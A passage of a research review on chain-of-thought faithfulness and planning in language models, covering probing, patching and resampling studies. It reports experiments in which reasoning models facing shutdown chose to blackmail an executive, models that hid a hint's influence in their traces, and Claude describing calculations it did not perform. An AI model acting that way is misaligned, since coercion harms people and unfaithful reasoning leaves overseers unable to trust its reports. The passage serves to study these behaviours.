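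In one planned case, the model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. Before it wrote the variable name "digits", a feature for "sort", the operation it was about to apply, was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model begin with a different variable, and the resulting program never sorted the digits and failed its tests. "Sort" is closer to a subgoal than "rabbit" is, because sorting the digits is a step towards the answer.

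An arithmetic example is less convincing. The model wrote the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the method identified an early plan for the "2" in n + 2. The earliest feature in this plan was active in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions, before the words that specify what to find, so the hidden state there can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted how the model read the task, which would also change the program and remove the "2".

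Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the arithmetic task, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features corrected the answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps the model choose better among plans rather than creating the ability to plan. However, the comparison favours the tuned model because they included only tasks it had solved.

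### From one word to several subgoals

Even the clearest of these plans is much simpler than a decomposition. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, but the line needed only one of them. The desk problem needs both the classroom total and the library total, so a model that plans its solution must represent both as goals, track which one it has finished, and encode that both contribute to the final sum.

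A rhyme is also closer, typically about eight tokens away, while a subgoal in a long trace may be hundreds of tokens ahead. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random samples, and the information in their hidden states about upcoming samples fell sharply with distance. The rhyme experiments can't establish whether a model would hold a subgoal for longer.

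A model may not need to store its subgoals. Most open models look up the rhyme word when they need it, and they could reread a word problem in the same way after each step. The trace could then look planned even if the model chose each subgoal only when it got there.

Ma and Rui suggest extending their method to multi-step reasoning, and the desk problem shows how this could work. Researchers would write two versions that differ only in the question, one asking for all the desks and the other only for those in the classrooms. They would start both solutions with the same line, "3 × 8 = 24", and patch the hidden states along that line from the classroom version into the full version. If those states hold the remaining subgoals, the model should stop at 24 without going on to the library. If the model instead attends back to the question, it should continue to 40, and only patching the hidden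 states at the question should make it stop.

This would test forward planning. Testing backward planning requires an earlier choice that depends on the later subgoal, as "an" depends on "accountant". The library calculation reuses the 8 desks in one classroom, so a model that has already planned it may first write "one classroom has 8 desks" on a separate line. Patching the line break before the solution to remove the library goal should make that line less common.

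A test of hierarchical planning would need a larger problem, in which finding the library total takes several steps of its own. If the model plans hierarchically, replacing the library goal with an office goal should change all of those steps but leave the classroom steps the same.

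## Interventions on the text: do the written steps match the computation?

When a solution needs more successive steps than fit in one forward pass, the text has to carry results forward, though perhaps not in the way it appears to. In the desk problem, the written steps match the computation if the model works out 24 at about the point where it writes it, then uses the written 24 to get 40.

A reader can't tell from the trace alone whether its steps match the computation. If the model had reached 40 before writing anything, the trace could read just as well, but the answer wouldn't depend on the written steps. A rambling trace full of false starts could still match the computation. Even a perfect match wouldn't explain why the model began with the classrooms or how it multiplied 3 by 8.

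### When each sub-answer becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether models' written steps match their computation on short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The problems take one to three operations, and every value is a single digit. The prompt included three worked examples of how to write the steps. For the problem above, a model would copy the equations, solve the second to get "B = 5", substitute it into the first to get "A = 1 + 5", and finish with "A = 6". Eight of the nine models solved at least 98% of the problems at every level of difficulty.

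The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each variable to the hidden states at every token and layer. They counted a value as readable once the probe at some layer was over 90% accurate. In all nine models, on problems like the one above, B became readable in the line "B = 5" and A in the line "A = 6". Each value typically became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it.

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), an earlier version of the study by the same authors, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, used the same types of problem and models but reported instead that models solve one-step sub-problems before the chain begins. The table shows how accurately the probes could read each value from Qwen2.5-7B before the chain began. C comes from a variant of the problem with an extra, irrelevant equation.

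| Value | Earlier version | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| B = 2 + 3 (needed for the answer) | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A = 1 + B (the answer) | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C = 4 + 5 (not needed) | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The 2026 paper doesn't explain the difference, but it reports that no equation appears in both the training and test problems, a control the earlier version doesn't mention. With single-digit numbers and results, there are only 110 possible sums and differences, so each would occur about 90 times in the 10,000 training problems. Without the control, a probe could learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5 even if the network had stored only the 2 and the 3. The control probably accounts for the difference, and it makes the later conclusion more reliable.

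Some information about B still seems to be present early, since 50.5% is well above the figure for A. In the problems with an irrelevant equation, B and C were about equally readable before the chain (47.7% and 43.7%), and the gap opened only when the model wrote out B and left out C. The result for C is therefore uncertain evidence for the 2026 paper's suggestion that models may avoid calculating values they don't need.

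### What happens when the chain changes

Kudo and colleagues also used patching to test whether the answer depends on the chain. In the earlier version, they took a problem containing B = 2 + 4, whose answer is 7, and patched in hidden states from a problem containing B = 2 + 3, whose answer is 6. When Qwen2.5-7B then wrote its own chain, it answered 6 in all 2,000 test cases. When they instead supplied the original chain, with B = 2 + 4, it answered 7 in all 2,000. The patched part of the problem statement therefore affected the answer only through the chain.

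The 2026 paper applied patching to the chain itself. To write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", Qwen2.5-7B relied on the hidden states at "B = 5" and not on those at "B = 2 + 3", which suggests that it reuses the written result instead of repeating the addition. Patching the equation for B in the problem statement had almost no effect on what the model wrote after "B =", and only a weak effect in models outside the Qwen family, so the models made little use of any early information about B.

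This is good evidence that the steps match the computation, but only for one narrow kind of problem. The examples in the prompt fixed the form of the chain, so the decomposition was not spontaneous. Each equation refers to at most one other variable, so no step combines two earlier results. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model can leave 24 in the text, work out 16, and then use both. Kudo and colleagues studied how the answer depends on the chain and left aside what determines its content.

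### Resampling one sentence

Ordinary traces don't follow a fixed form, so researchers can't list the sub-answers in advance. They can still test each sentence by removing it and letting the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this in four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
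2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model finish it another 100 times.
3. From this second set, discard the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

They measured the difference as

importance = Σ p(a) ln (p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a without the sentence, q(a) is the share with it, and the sum covers all the answers. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose a sentence raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 90%, and all the other runs give the same wrong answer. Its importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

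"Thought Anchors" tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

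An older test gave the opposite ranking, with calculations changing the answers most. In that test, researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately.

One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the tests differ. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. In the resampled runs, accuracy fell as the model pursued 20, then rose sharply at the 13th sentence, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Making the model answer at that point didn't reveal the change, because it hadn't yet done the conversion.

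A calculation can score low under resampling even when the answer depends on it. If we cut "3 × 8 = 24" from the desk trace, a model that has just written "Classroom desks:" will almost certainly calculate 24 again and use it to reach the same answer, 40. Resampling measures how much it matters that the model wrote this sentence instead of another, and a plan has more plausible alternatives than a multiplication does.

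The planning label is also much broader than decomposition. It covered 15.5% of sentences, far more than the share of steps that Pardinas and colleagues labelled as subgoal setting. The result shows that choosing an approach matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of splitting a problem from the effect of other planning.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated only modestly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones.

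### Ideas that come back

A model may put a removed idea back a few sentences later, so deleting it once makes it look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. Their main tests involved decisions rather than problem solving. Four reasoning models, each acting as a company's email assistant, learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. The researchers studied traces in which the models decided to blackmail the executive.

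After a single deletion, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When the researchers compared only the runs in which the deleted idea never returned, planning sentences had more effect than most others. Statements about the model's own survival read like motives for the blackmail, but they were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the decision.

The results of inserting text by hand can be hard to interpret. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, handwritten sentences barely changed the outcome, while sentences the model might have written itself at that point had much larger effects. On MATH problems, however, handwritten sentences changed the immediate direction of the reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the model's own sentences. If a researcher changes "24" to "34" and the answer stays at 40, the model may have ignored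 the number, or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

A trace can also influence the answer without stating the real reason for it. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, for example that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening of each into a prompt with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The copied text therefore influenced the later steps, but a reader could not tell from it where the bias came from.

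### Decorative steps and a misleading account of addition

Other evidence suggests that many written steps have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its causal effect on the answer and finds that only a small share matter on common reasoning benchmarks. Steps that matter and steps that have little effect are often mixed together in the same trace. The paper calls its method approximate and notes that it may miss some causal paths. A step could score low because the model could easily have recovered the same information elsewhere.

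A well-known mismatch occurs in simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimates the approximate sum, while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

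Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. The example is strong evidence that a model's description of its internal process can be wrong. It is weaker evidence against the kind of match that Kudo and colleagues tested, because Claude explained its answer after giving it and had no written steps to use when computing it. If it had first written that 6 + 9 = 15 and carried the 1, later tokens could have relied on those results.

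The example also shows that a written step can match the model's computation without showing how the model carries out that step. When a trace contains the line "36 + 59 = 95", the model may well compute 95 at that point and use it later. The line is then a real step in the solution, even though the network adds the numbers by a method that isn't taught in school.

### Training on traces from other problems

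In a more radical challenge, *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell, based on the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. Every line of such a trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the whole trace is valid.

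The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained one version on correct traces and another on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a search of some other maze. They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the same two kinds of traces. The table shows how many test mazes the models solved.

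| Traces in training | From scratch, mazes without loops | From scratch, mazes with loops | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, new type of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not reported | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Irrelevant traces helped the networks trained from scratch as much as correct ones did, or more. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised the share of solved mazes from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid traces among the solutions fell from 81% to 43%. Puduppully and colleagues' word-problem networks also reached many correct answers through invalid solutions. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that accuracy may improve because the training traces follow a consistent pattern,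 whatever they mean.

The main reply is that these small networks were trained on formal traces and wrote irrelevant steps because the researchers had taught them to. A model trained on ordinary text, where worked steps usually lead to the answer, is much more likely to use them. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text doesn't need an interpretable meaning.

Their own test of a pretrained model supports this reply. They note that Qwen3-8B, which solved about 1% of familiar mazes before any fine-tuning, solved far more after training on irrelevant traces. But fine-tuning on paths alone worked just as well, so the gain didn't come from the traces. Across five types of maze, training on irrelevant traces beat training without traces on only one, by half a percentage point. Correct traces helped a lot on the new type of maze in the table, but they didn't help on every type.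 On one type of cave-like maze, the model did better without any traces.

Correct traces are also harder to write because they have to follow the maze for thousands of tokens, whereas irrelevant ones only have to look like a search. This difficulty may have held back the small networks trained on correct traces. In mazes without loops, the first error was a malformed line in 36% of outputs across all the tests for the network trained on correct traces, compared with 10% for the network trained on shuffled traces.

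Even so, irrelevant text raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. The extra tokens may have given the network more places to process the maze in parallel, much as strings of filler numbers seemed to help Gemini 3 Pro answer multi-hop questions. Alternatively, searches of other mazes may have taught the network about grids in general. In either case, irrelevant text could not extend a sequence of calculations, because that requires text that depends on the problem.

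### When the steps are needed

How well the text matches the computation seems to depend mainly on what the model can do without writing. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a probe could predict the final answers to sports questions, which mostly require recalling facts, before the chain of thought began, but struggled on a logic task. Tele-Lens likewise found early signs of the answer on some knowledge questions but not on Parity.

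The evidence that the written steps match the computation is strongest for problems the model can't solve in a single forward pass. The model then has no early answer to justify, so it has to rely on the written results. When it can reach the answer without the steps, it may write them just because it usually does. The steps could still influence the answer, but a sensible-looking trace is little evidence that they did.

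However, a model that can answer directly doesn't necessarily work out the answer before it writes a chain of reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of the two-step problems that Kudo and colleagues used when the examples in the prompt gave only final answers. With those examples, probes could read the answer in advance 41% of the time, compared with only 18% when the model was going to write out a chain. The model seems to do more of the work early when it has to answer at once than when it can write out the steps.

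Written steps can also fail to match the computation when a problem is too hard for the model. Anthropic found that Claude computed the square root of 64 as a step towards the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Their method captures only part of what the network computes, so they could have missed it. But when they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to it. So the written steps match the computation only when the model can carry them out and the problem requires them.

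A long trace is likely to mix these cases. It may contain results the model needs, sums it could have done without writing, checks on an answer that is already settled, and a few steps it can't really perform. An average score for the whole trace would hide these differences.

The desk problem is a poor test because a current model can probably solve it in one pass. A better test would use a larger version that the model usually gets wrong when it has to answer immediately but right when it writes out the steps. Researchers could then change one sub-total and check whether the final total changes by the same amount while the other sub-totals stay the same.
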